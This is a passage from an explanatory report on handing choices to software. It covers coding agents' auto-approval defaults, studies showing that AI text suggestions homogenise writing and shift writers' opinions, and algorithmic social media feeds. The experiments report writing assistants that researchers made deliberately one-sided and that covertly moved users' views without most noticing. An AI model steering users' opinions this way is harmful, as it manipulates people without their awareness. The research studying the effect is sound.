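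Anthropic also now decides what an agent may do without asking, a decision users used to make one action at a time. Its standard rules apply to anyone who doesn't write their own, and the company can change them. In March, the classifier's standard rules blocked the agent from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, the shared copy that everyone on a team builds on. By November, they allowed it. A team that wants a person to check this step has to add a rule requiring a prompt. Users can also tell the agent "don't push", but that instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

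OpenAI and GitHub have built automatic reviewers too, and their products still start by asking the user.

| Tool | Starting setting | What can run without a prompt | Automatic reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | Auto mode | File reads, edits inside the project, and whatever else the classifier allows | On |
| Codex, September 2026 | Ask for approval | Edits and routine commands inside the project | Off until the user turns it on |
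| GitHub Copilot in VS Code, November 2026 | Manual permissions | Common read-only commands and anything already approved | Off until the user selects it and confirms a warning |

The Codex default asks much less often than Claude Code's old default did, because it gives the agent a confined workspace. In an illustrative count from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside that boundary. The other 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which denied seven, and only three ended with the agent stopping to ask a person. OpenAI's documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is accurate about what the agent can reach. But a company with good automatic review evidently doesn't have to make it the default. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends that people begin most tasks with "Ask for approval", and VS Code's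 *Manage approvals and permissions* lists manual permissions as the default. Since June, GitHub has let companies stop their employees from skipping the prompts (*Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026).

The evidence suggests that users were no longer really deciding on most single commands, because they were tired and approved almost anything. But setting the general rules for what the assistant may do without asking was a real decision, and Anthropic now makes it for users who never open the settings.

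Less evidence supports the extension to other Claude apps, since Anthropic's published figures cover only Claude Code. In its research on autonomy, the company notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. Nobody can test an email to a colleague this way. Two users of auto mode still require Claude to ask permission when it would be communicating with someone else in their name. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode in every session but has configured it not to approve emails or Slack messages. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for all the code he writes but switches back to manual when Claude reviews a colleague's work on his behalf.

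## How do text suggestions change what people write and believe?

A writer can't test an email before sending it, so they have only their own sense of whether the words say what they meant. Text suggestions appear while that sense is still forming. A person who pauses after typing "I've thought about the spring project and" may see a suggested ending in grey before they have decided how to finish the sentence.

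Predictive text began as an aid to typing, and each stage of its development has left users with less to type and less to work out. Phone keyboards offered one to three likely next words. Gmail's Smart Reply, introduced in 2015, put three short answers under a message, and Smart Compose, from 2018, finished the user's sentence if they pressed Tab. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, pointed out in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that Gmail now offers to write entire emails.

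### Why likely text is typical text

A language model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next word. To suggest a phrase, the program adds a probable word and repeats the calculation. The probability of the whole phrase is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "Sounds" has a 10% chance of opening a reply and "good" has a 60% chance of following it, "Sounds good" has a 6% chance. Each unusual detail lowers the total sharply, so a specific sentence gets a low probability even when it is exactly what somebody wants to say.

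Suppose 100 people decline a spring project. Ten write "Sorry, I'm too busy this spring", and the other 90 each give a different reason, such as a sister's wedding or a dislike of the client. Being too busy is the most likely reply, even though 90 of the 100 people would not have written it. If a text-suggestion program shows that reply to everyone and a third of those 90 accept it, the number of people who send it rises from 10 to 40. This happens even though the program correctly predicted the most likely reply and everyone could still have given their own reason.

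Greg Corrado, a Google researcher, wrote in 2015 that a prototype of Smart Reply suggested "I love you" in reply to almost any message, because the phrase is so common in email. Google's engineers corrected for this by favouring replies that suited the particular message over ones that would suit any message. Developers can also add randomness to the choice of words, or train a model on the user's old emails. That training would pull the writer towards their own past habits and away from the average person's.

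In 2020, Kenneth Arnold and colleagues tested how predictive text affects writing by asking people to caption images with and without it. The captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words that the system had not predicted. People also typed faster with suggestions, although quick typists gained less. In 2023, Jess Hohenstein and colleagues gave smart replies to pairs of people chatting online. The pairs wrote faster, used more positive language, and rated each other as closer and more cooperative. Some of this warmth evidently came from the suggestions, but people who suspected their partner of using them rated that partner worse.

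### Writing that grows more alike

A writer can gain from suggestions that make everyone's writing more uniform. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with access to story ideas from the language model GPT-4. Readers found these writers' stories more creative and better written, with the least creative writers improving most, but the stories also resembled one another more. No writer had a reason to refuse the help, because the loss of variety affected people reading the whole collection.

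What counts as typical depends on whose writing the model learned from. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 people who had always lived in India and 58 who had always lived in the United States. They all wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and then an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half received short completions from GPT-4o. For Indian participants, the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

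The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A program trained to tell which country an essay came from was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the leave emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Those emails mention no dishes or festivals, so the suggestions seem to have changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. With suggestions, Indian writers came closer to unaided Americans than American writers did to unaided Indians.

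In the essays on the Hindu festival of Diwali, one participant who wrote without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, who had suggestions, wrote of family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth", which could describe almost any holiday. Essays on biryani written without AI named regional recipes and side dishes, while the assisted ones praised "rich flavors and spices". Better grammar doesn't explain the change, because errors fell by a similar amount in both countries.

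The evidence that people changed their preferences is weaker. Three Indian essays named sushi as a favourite food with suggestions and none did without them, and Indian public figures appeared in 44% of essays with suggestions and 54% without, but these gaps amount to a handful of people. The main comparison is also less certain than its statistics imply, because it treats nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as separate observations although only 118 people wrote them. Some of the convergence could also be welcome. Indian participants used a wider range of words with suggestions, reaching the American level. Agarwal and colleagues count this as a loss of difference, but some of the participants might call it an improvement.

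A much larger British experiment, reported in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. The researchers asked 1,501 adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version of each paragraph, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. More than 10,000 readers rated both versions without knowing which was which. The assisted paragraphs varied less than the unaided ones on 22 of the 29 qualities the readers judged.

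Part of the reason is that the assistants changed weak paragraphs most. Writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unusually hesitant gained 18 points in apparent confidence on a 100-point scale, while those who already seemed very sure gained fewer than 3. Bringing poor writers up to the standard of good ones also makes them sound more alike to readers.

Some tools make people's writing more uniform than others do. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in text suggestions, cites work by Padmakumar and He on essays that people wrote with different models. How uniform the essays were depended on how varied each model's suggestions were.

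### Whether the writer's opinion moves too

People can write in a borrowed style and keep their own views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch, then at Cornell, and his colleagues tested whether they do. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had given a hidden instruction to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

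Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue in a given sentence that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. On average, they still wrote 63% of their sentences alone and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The shift was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Only 10% of participants who agreed with their assistant noticed that its suggestions were one-sided, and even among those who disagreed with it, only 30% did.

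The experiment lacked a record of participants' earlier opinions because the researchers didn't ask for them beforehand, in case stating a view made people stick to it. They relied instead on random assignment to make the groups alike, and on asking participants afterwards what they used to think, but the suggestions had slightly affected those recollections too.

### The two experiments of 2026

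Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell, worked with Jakesch, Naaman and others to fill this gap. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later.

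*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. One group wrote without help. A second saw suggestions from the model GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long and all in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing Tab. A third had no suggestions but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion in a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

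On a five-point scale, the people who wrote with suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the people who wrote unaided. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list.

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, which the 2023 study had not done. They then assigned each person one of four topics: the death penalty, votes for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms, or fracking. The newer model GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant who had typed "In my view" saw a continuation arguing that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People who received suggestions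 moved from their earlier opinion towards the position in the suggestions, while the control group's opinions didn't shift.

Half a point is a substantial change for one short essay. The same average would result if half the participants had softened or firmed up their views by one point, or if one in eight had gone from a firm no to a firm yes.

Roughly three-quarters of the people who received biased suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. In the first experiment, about 30% of the participants who were shown suggestions accepted none of them, yet their views shifted too. Because these people selected themselves, comparing them with the control group is less reliable. But in the 2023 study, the people who rejected suggestions were mostly those who disagreed with the assistant. If the same was true here, this group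 would have started further from the AI's view than the average participant, and the comparison would understate how far they moved.

### Why the warnings failed

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected people to resist the suggestions if they knew about the bias, partly because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. In the second experiment, they told some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and others immediately after it. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. With 1,097 people divided among several groups, the experiment may have missed a small benefit, but it would probably have detected a large one.

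People who are warned about false claims can check whether each claim is true, but they will find little to object to this way in a one-sided set of reasonable arguments. The sentence about the Eighth Amendment states a real position in American law, and a careful reader could accept it without ever being shown the case for the other side. The bias lies in what the assistant leaves out, which people can't spot by inspecting one suggestion at a time.

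Participants who were warned that the assistant showed only one side moved as far as the others. This also counts against the most innocent explanation of the shift, that a person who reads several good arguments for testing and none against might reasonably move a little towards it. Someone who knows they are seeing only one side should discount what they read, as we would discount a lawyer's closing speech.

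Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would need to appear beside each suggestion while the person is writing. Röttger and colleagues tested something close to this with another 669 writers, in an experiment about how writers come across to readers. Some writers saw a pop-up notice saying that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They had to acknowledge it before editing the assistant's paragraph and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own. The notice had no reliable effect on how often they edited the assistant's paragraph or preferred it to their own.

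### Possible explanations

Convenience explains some of the change in what people write. In the experiment on social media, the assistant's view influenced people who finished in under 160 seconds almost twice as much as those who took four to six minutes. But the slower group had plenty of time to write five sentences and was still clearly affected. Convenience also wouldn't explain why people would repeat the assistant's view in a survey afterwards, when typing is no longer a burden.

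New information probably contributes as well, since the suggestions contained arguments that some people hadn't considered. But it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the list of arguments had less effect than the suggestions did. The comparison isn't perfect, since people read the list once, before starting, whereas the suggestions kept appearing and fitted the sentence in progress. Jakesch and colleagues also found that the posts differed by about the same amount from the first sentence to the last. If the arguments had gradually won people over, the posts should have moved further towards the assistant's side with each sentence.

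The remaining explanation is the act of writing. Psychologists have long known that people tend to be more persuaded by arguments they produce themselves than by arguments they hear. Williams-Ceci names three ways this might happen. People may adjust their opinion to match what they just wrote because the mismatch is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). They may infer their opinion from their own words, as they might infer from an empty plate that they were hungry (self-perception). Or the arguments they just used may come to mind first when they answer the survey (biased scanning). The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

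In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how this might happen. They interviewed 19 people right after a writing session, with a replay of it on screen. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, tracing which of 20 topics, such as addiction or bullying, came up in the suggestions and in the essays.

Suggestions often arrived before people had searched their memory for something to say, which is usually thought to be how writing starts. One interviewee was framing a sentence in their mind when the grey text appeared, and another said they had stopped thinking about what they were writing and were reading instead. Bhat and colleagues describe the writer's question changing from "What do I think about this?" to "Do I agree with this suggestion?" It is easy to answer yes to the second question, because a person would accept many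 true statements about social media that they wouldn't have chosen to make.

One participant accepted a suggested sentence about social media connecting people around the world, found it rather generic, and added their own experience to explain why it was true. The writer was then using their own experience to support a claim that came from the assistant. Others argued against suggestions they disliked, and so still spent their essays on the assistant's topic.

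The session records fit this account. If at least one suggestion had touched on a topic, the odds that the participant wrote about it in their own words, excluding any accepted text, were 1.65 times higher. This could explain how suggestions influence people who accept none of them. But the suggestions continued whatever the participant had already typed, so someone who mentioned bullying would see more about bullying. Part of the link therefore comes from the writer influencing the suggestions. That can't explain the whole link, because participants were randomly assigned the critical assistant, and those who got it wrote more about harms overall.

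Another possibility is that people mistake the suggestion for a thought of their own. Something like this may happen when writers deny any influence, but the interviews suggest that people can miss the influence without misremembering where an idea came from. Watching the replay, one participant readily said that they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own. Another recalled that the suggestions had turned their thoughts towards the drawbacks of social media and away from its advantages. They could identify where the ideas came from when shown the replay, but had no reason to ask while they were writing.

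Participants' confidence that they could refuse suggestions seems to have replaced actually refusing them. "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back," said one participant, who admitted having moved away from a neutral starting point. The participant could reject each suggestion, but couldn't choose which ideas appeared or see the ones that didn't.

### How far the results apply to ordinary assistants

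The experiments on belief used assistants that the researchers had deliberately made one-sided. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong bias to find out whether such influence was possible, and 86% of their assistant's complete sentences supported the assigned side. A commercial assistant may lean different ways on different questions, or follow whatever the user seems to believe. In either case, we would expect a smaller or less consistent shift in belief.

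The tasks were also brief. Participants in the 2023 study spent about six minutes on it on average, and everyone gave their opinion soon after writing. Dolan notes that nobody knows whether the shift lasts for weeks or whether repeated exposure adds to it. Someone who writes with suggestions every day might shift further each time, become more wary, or settle at a new position after the first week. Most of the evidence also comes from one circle of researchers. Naaman co-wrote both studies of belief, *Reactive Writers*, and the comparison between India and the United States, so a replication by an unconnected team would be very useful.

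The British experiment partly addresses the first limitation, because nobody had told its assistants to take a side. Readers still judged the writers to be 4.5 points more extreme in their politics, on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. The three companies' models changed these impressions in the same direction, so the cause probably isn't one firm's design. However, this differs from the effect Williams-Ceci and colleagues found. An assistant with no assigned position seems to exaggerate the opinion a writer already has, and the readers' ratings don't show whether the writer then came to hold the stronger view.

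The exaggeration may still affect other people. In a later part of the same research, with another 8,798 readers, the more an assistant had distorted a writer's opinion, the more readers trusted the writer and the more persuasive they found the assistant's writing.

### What writers gain

The time saved varies widely between studies. In the experiment in India and the United States, suggestions cut the average time per task by 35% for Indian participants (from 278 to 180 seconds) and by 30% for Americans (from 232 to 161 seconds). In the 2023 experiment, participants took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5% sooner. Reading used up much of the time they saved on typing, with suggestions on the screen for nearly two minutes of a four-minute session. The assistant in the India and US experiment was newer and offered at most ten words at a time, which people can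 judge at a glance.

People writing in a second language have the most to gain from text suggestions and tend to rely on them more. Indian participants took 53% of their text from the assistant, compared with 42% for Americans. Each suggestion they accepted sped up their writing less, probably because they had to change more of them to suit what they meant. In the British experiment, assistance roughly quadrupled the odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker. Someone whose job applications have gone unanswered because of awkward phrasing may value that far more than they mind sounding like other applicants.

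British writers preferred the assistant's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. They had already written their own, so they can't have chosen the assistant's to save effort. Just over half of those who preferred it said they did so because it reflected their opinion better. Some people find it hard to put their thoughts into words, and a machine's wording can come closer to what they think than their own first attempt.

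But when asked in general terms, the same writers objected to an assistant making their politics look more extreme, which these paragraphs did. They approved of the text without knowing, or perhaps without weighing, how it would make them look. Röttger and colleagues then trained a system to choose, from several versions, one closer to the writer's real position. The system reduced the distortion, but writers accepted its choices less often.

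### When the writer is still the author

Approving a text is weak evidence that a person formed the judgment it expresses, because people approve so readily. British writers edited the assistant's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of those edits were minor. Whoever approves a text is usually considered its author, which works for accountability, as when a minister is responsible for a speech that an official drafted.

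We take ideas from books, colleagues and arguments over dinner, and nobody thinks we have lost our agency, so requiring every idea to come from the writer would be too strict. Choi Kiyeong, a former professor of engineering at Seoul National University, remarks in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective* that the influence of AI suggestions may not be surprising, given how easily eloquent people persuade us. But a persuasive colleague is visibly someone else with their own view, while grey suggested text continues the writer's sentence in the first person.

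A more useful test is whether the writer would have said the same thing if the assistant had leaned the other way. Someone who would have refused the spring project whatever appeared in the reply box is the author of the refusal, even if the program supplied every word. If they would have sent whichever reply they saw, acceptance or refusal, the program made the decision. The experiment on social media applied this test to groups by randomly assigning the assistant's side. The ten-point gap in the survey implies that the stated opinions of about one participant in ten, possibly more, depended on the assistant. We can't tell from the gap which participants these were, and they probably wouldn't know themselves.

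Writers therefore best protect their position by settling it before the assistant contributes. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine", he told Science News. The British results offer a rough test of this habit because the assistants worked from different amounts of the writer's own material.

| What the assistant received | Average change in how readers rated the writer (points out of 100) |
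|---|---|
| A rating of how far the writer agreed with the proposal | 10.5 |
| The writer's reasons, as bullet points | 10.2 |
| The writer's full paragraph, with a request to improve it | 6.0 |
| The writer's full paragraph, with a request to rewrite it | 4.8 |

Giving the AI reasons as well as a rating barely reduced the distortion. Giving it a full paragraph cut the distortion roughly in half, presumably because a paragraph sets the tone and degree of certainty as well as the argument. Even so, writers who finish their own paragraph and ask only for improvements will usually get back a somewhat more confident and more extreme version of what they wrote, and will usually prefer it.

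## How did feeds of followed accounts become feeds chosen by software?

People who open a social media app usually haven't decided what to look at, but they have already chosen whom to befriend or follow. A feed of those people's posts follows that earlier choice. The largest apps first changed the order of the posts, then added posts from accounts the user had never chosen. People now spend much of their time on these apps looking at the added posts.

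In Facebook's first years, keeping up with friends meant visiting their profiles one at a time. News Feed, launched in September 2006, collected their updates on one page. Many users protested that it exposed their activity too widely, but it saved a lot of clicking, and their own lists of friends still determined whose updates could appear. The main changes since then, in social media and in streaming, were these:

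| Year | Product | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Facebook | The home page opens on a ranked selection of posts, with a chronological view alongside |
| 2012 | YouTube | Recommendations start to favour videos that people watch for longer over those that attract the most clicks |
| 2012 | Netflix | The next episode starts by itself |
| 2015 | Spotify | Discover Weekly gives each listener a new playlist every Monday, chosen by software |
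| 2016 | Twitter and Instagram | Ranked feeds replace chronological ones as the starting view |
| 2018 | TikTok | The app reaches the United States with a feed that doesn't depend on following anyone |
| 2020–21 | Instagram, then Facebook | Reels brings in short videos from strangers |

### Changing the order of the posts

Someone who follows 300 accounts that each post once a day, but who reads only 60 posts a day, will miss 240 posts a day however the app orders them. A chronological feed shows the 60 most recent posts, while a ranked feed uses the person's past behaviour to predict how likely they are to respond to each of the 300 and puts the most likely ones first.

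Instagram gave this reason when it announced ranking in 2016, saying that people missed an average of 70% of the posts in their feeds. It also promised that every post would still be there, in a different order. If the predictions are good, ranking is amplification because it helps people get more from the accounts they picked, but the software now decides which 240 posts they miss.

The order of posts in a feed strongly influences which ones people engage with, though people seldom notice. In *The Ranking Effect* (Chan and Saha, 2025), 585 people browsed a simulated version of Reddit's feed of popular posts. Everyone saw the same posts, but in different orders, and a post near the bottom received about 40% less engagement than the same post near the top. Participants rarely gave the order as a reason for their choices. They also didn't judge the higher posts to be more relevant, trustworthy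 or well made, so they don't seem to have read a high position as a recommendation. They probably just reached those posts first. An app can therefore change what people read without removing any posts.

### Posts from accounts the user never chose

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls posts from accounts a user has friended or followed "connected content" and posts from all other accounts "unconnected content". By itself, ranking only changes the order of connected content. TikTok showed that an app could do without connected content.

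*Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an antitrust ruling by the US District Court for the District of Columbia, describes how TikTok's For You page works. Software analyses the user's behaviour, searches the app's videos and predicts which one the user will most want to see next. TikTok users can follow accounts, but they spend more than 70% of their time in the app on the For You page. A new user who has given no instructions still gets a full feed. Users can choose to swipe past a video, but only after it has begun to play.

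Meta copied the format with Reels. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that the company put Reels into every tab of the app, including the main feed. As a result, people who had never looked for videos by strangers saw them among their friends' photos.

Following an account now has much less influence on what people see in their feeds. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, reports Mosseri's view that following stopped working as a tool once recommendations took over the main feed. The software instead relies more on what people do, both inside and outside the app. According to Dima (2026), in *Meta a anunțat cea mai importantă schimbare de algoritm din ultimii ani*, Meta announced in June 2026 that it would also use people's shopping and gaming on other companies' services to shape their feeds, unless they turn off a setting.

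### Episodes and songs that start by themselves

Streaming services took a similar path, though their customers began by choosing titles from a catalogue. Software now selects the rows on each Netflix member's home page and the titles in them. These selections change without announcement. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which analyses an experiment on 8.6 million Netflix subscribers, describes a standard version of the service that receives algorithm updates as engineers release them. Most members have this version, so the software that chooses their rows in April may differ from the software that chose them in February.

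Viewers still have to press play on a show in a personalised row, but autoplay removes that step between episodes. The next episode starts unless the viewer does something within five seconds of the prompt. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer gives the person a limited time to veto an action before carrying it out.

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) measured how viewing changes when people have to choose to keep watching. The researchers recruited 76 moderate to heavy Netflix users in the United States and told a randomly chosen half to turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. A browser extension checked the setting, and participants supplied their Netflix viewing records, including those for the previous six months. With autoplay off, people watched 21 fewer minutes a day on average, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter.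 They also left about 24 seconds more between programmes.

The longer pauses explain very little of the reduction. A viewer who watches four episodes has three gaps, so the extra seconds add up to little more than a minute. Most of the difference must come from people who stopped watching when they had to press a button to continue. The button was still on the screen, so all of them could still watch the next episode.

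The study had only 76 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the effect might fade after a few months. Participants shared their accounts with about two other people on average, so some of the viewing wasn't theirs. The researchers also excluded anyone who had already turned autoplay off, the people most likely to dislike it. Participants generally felt in control of their viewing before the study, and they disagreed about whether turning autoplay off was worth the lost convenience.

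Brennan Schaffner, the lead author, told UChicago News in *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay* that five seconds is hardly enough time for viewers to return to what they came for. Turning autoplay off takes more effort than letting the countdown run. At the time of the experiment, viewers could turn it off only in the browser version of Netflix, but 92% of the participants typically watched on a smart television.

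Spotify offers both kinds of help. The software picks the songs in Discover Weekly, but the listener has to open the playlist. When an album finishes, Spotify can keep playing similar songs, so a listener who does nothing leaves the next choice to the software. Background music may be a good thing to delegate, since many people put it on to stop thinking about what to play.

### What Americans now see

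The best figures on the outcome come from an antitrust case against Meta. The Federal Trade Commission sued the company in 2020, claiming it held a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps where people keep up with friends and family. Meta replied that its apps now compete with TikTok and YouTube. In November 2025 the court agreed with Meta, partly because of how people spend their time on Facebook and Instagram.

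| Measure, for users in the United States | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on friends' content, January 2025 | 17% | 7% |
| Fall in that share over two years | Almost a quarter | More than a third |
| Friends' original posts as a share of the main feed | Under 15% | 5% |
| Growth in Reels' share of time over two years | More than doubled | More than tripled |

Calculated back from later figures, the share of time people spent on friends' content at the start of 2023 was about 22% on Facebook and 11% on Instagram. Most of the shift away from friends' content had therefore already happened, but it was still continuing.

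The other 83% and 93% can include posts from newspapers, singers and other accounts that users chose to follow, so software didn't necessarily choose all of it. On Instagram, though, strangers' videos take up more than half of Americans' time, because they spend most of it watching Reels, which the court found consist entirely of unconnected content. The figures are also shares of time, so the minutes spent on friends' posts could have fallen by less if people were using the apps for longer. They come from Meta's internal records, and Meta stood to win the case by showing how little its apps still depended on friends. The court accepted them after a trial of more than six weeks in which the government could challenge them.

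### The court's six causes

The court attributes the change to six developments. The first was the spread of smartphones, which 35% of Americans owned in 2011 and 91% owned by 2024. With a phone always at hand, people began to keep up with friends in group chats, which many preferred to announcing things to a thousand acquaintances. At the same time, mobile data became fast and cheap enough for people to watch video anywhere.

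Recommendation software also improved. Apps could now search millions of strangers' videos for the most interesting post to show a user, instead of looking only among friends' posts. Meanwhile, friends' posts were getting less interesting. Someone who joined Facebook at university might, ten years later, still be connected to everyone they had met at a party in their first term. A group of Meta executives noted in 2022 that many users' friend lists were stale.

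TikTok then combined these conditions in one product, and Meta added Reels to keep users from leaving. The last cause is that people became reluctant to post publicly and sent things to particular friends instead, which left the apps with fewer friends' posts to show. One internal Meta document called it "almost impossible" to increase the number of friends' posts in people's feeds, and another said the company was running out of them.

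This account fits the idea of drift well, since hardly anyone involved was choosing the overall outcome. A user who moved a conversation to a group chat wasn't asking for a feed full of strangers. But the six causes aren't independent of Meta's decisions. The court says that the other five changes both caused the decline in public posting and were reinforced by it. If a holiday photo has to compete with the most engaging videos in the world, fewer friends will see it, and the person who posted it has less reason to post another. The court had to decide which companies Meta competes with, which didn't require determining how much each cause contributed or whether a different feed would have kept people posting.

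### What happened when researchers turned the ranking off

If ranked feeds have changed people's opinions as well as what they see, turning the ranking off might change those opinions back. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move a random selection of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election.

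Fortune (2023) reported that people spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and more on TikTok, YouTube and other sites. The mix of political content they saw also changed substantially. But Guess and colleagues detected no effect on political attitudes or on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

A related experiment makes the null result easier to believe. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users during the same election. Those users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably.

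People disagreed about what such results meant for Meta. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reports that Talia Stroud, who helped lead the research, said the papers didn't support everything Meta's Nick Clegg had claimed about them, and that a representative of the journal Science told Meta the findings didn't exonerate it. Meta's ranking had been in place for years by 2020, so an experiment that removes it for long-time users can show the effects of three months without it, but not how it affected them when they first encountered it.

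### What happened when researchers turned it on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching between X's two feeds in both directions. X, formerly Twitter, lets users choose between a "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order, and a "For you" feed, which reorders those posts, hides some and adds others from accounts the user doesn't follow. In the summer of 2023, the researchers, working without X's cooperation, randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the experiment.

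Of these, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed, the default on X, and 1,206 had been using the chronological one. Within each group, some people kept their feed and others switched, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals where the paper states them.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
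|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

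None of the attitude effects in the right-hand column is distinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected people's wellbeing either.

Turning the algorithm on had small effects, but not trivial ones for just seven weeks. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. On one question, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The change seems to have been mainly among Republicans and independents, with little among Democrats, but the sample was too small to be sure.

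The part of the experiment that turned the algorithm off was three times as large as the other part, so a lack of data doesn't explain why turning it off had no effect. For the combined measure of attitudes, the reported result implies an interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A reversal as large as the original shift would be well outside that interval.

### Why the effect lasted

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts that people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. It contained slightly more liberal content and considerably more conservative content. Some users who saw these posts then followed the people who wrote them. At the end of the study, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account, compared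 with 8% of those who didn't switch.

A browser extension let the researchers see some participants' feeds under both settings, including the one they weren't using. If people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm returned to the chronological feed, their share of posts from conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points higher than that of people who had never switched, an increase of 60%. The interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points, because only 599 people in the whole experiment ran the extension at the end.

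Turning the algorithm off had no such effect. People kept following the same accounts, which may be why their opinions didn't change either. This could also reconcile the results with those of Guess and colleagues, who turned the ranking off but never on.

The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from Hodler's university, states that these follows explain the asymmetry. The paper says only that they help to explain it, which is more accurate. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who turned it off had been using it for an unknown time and had never sought out the chronological feed. Those who began on the chronological feed had chosen it, so they may have wanted more control and may respond differently to new content. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age,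 education and similar characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

The results also come from one platform at one time. X in 2023 had a new owner and an unusually political audience, and its engineers could change the algorithm during the study without telling anyone. Most participants reported for themselves whether they had kept to their assigned feed, and about 85% said they had. It is uncertain whether the results would be the same on Facebook, where many connections still began offline in 2020.

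### Whether users can switch back

A company that makes a ranked feed the default can point out that users who dislike it can switch back to the old one. The experiment on X suggests that switching back changes how posts are selected but does not change which accounts the user follows.

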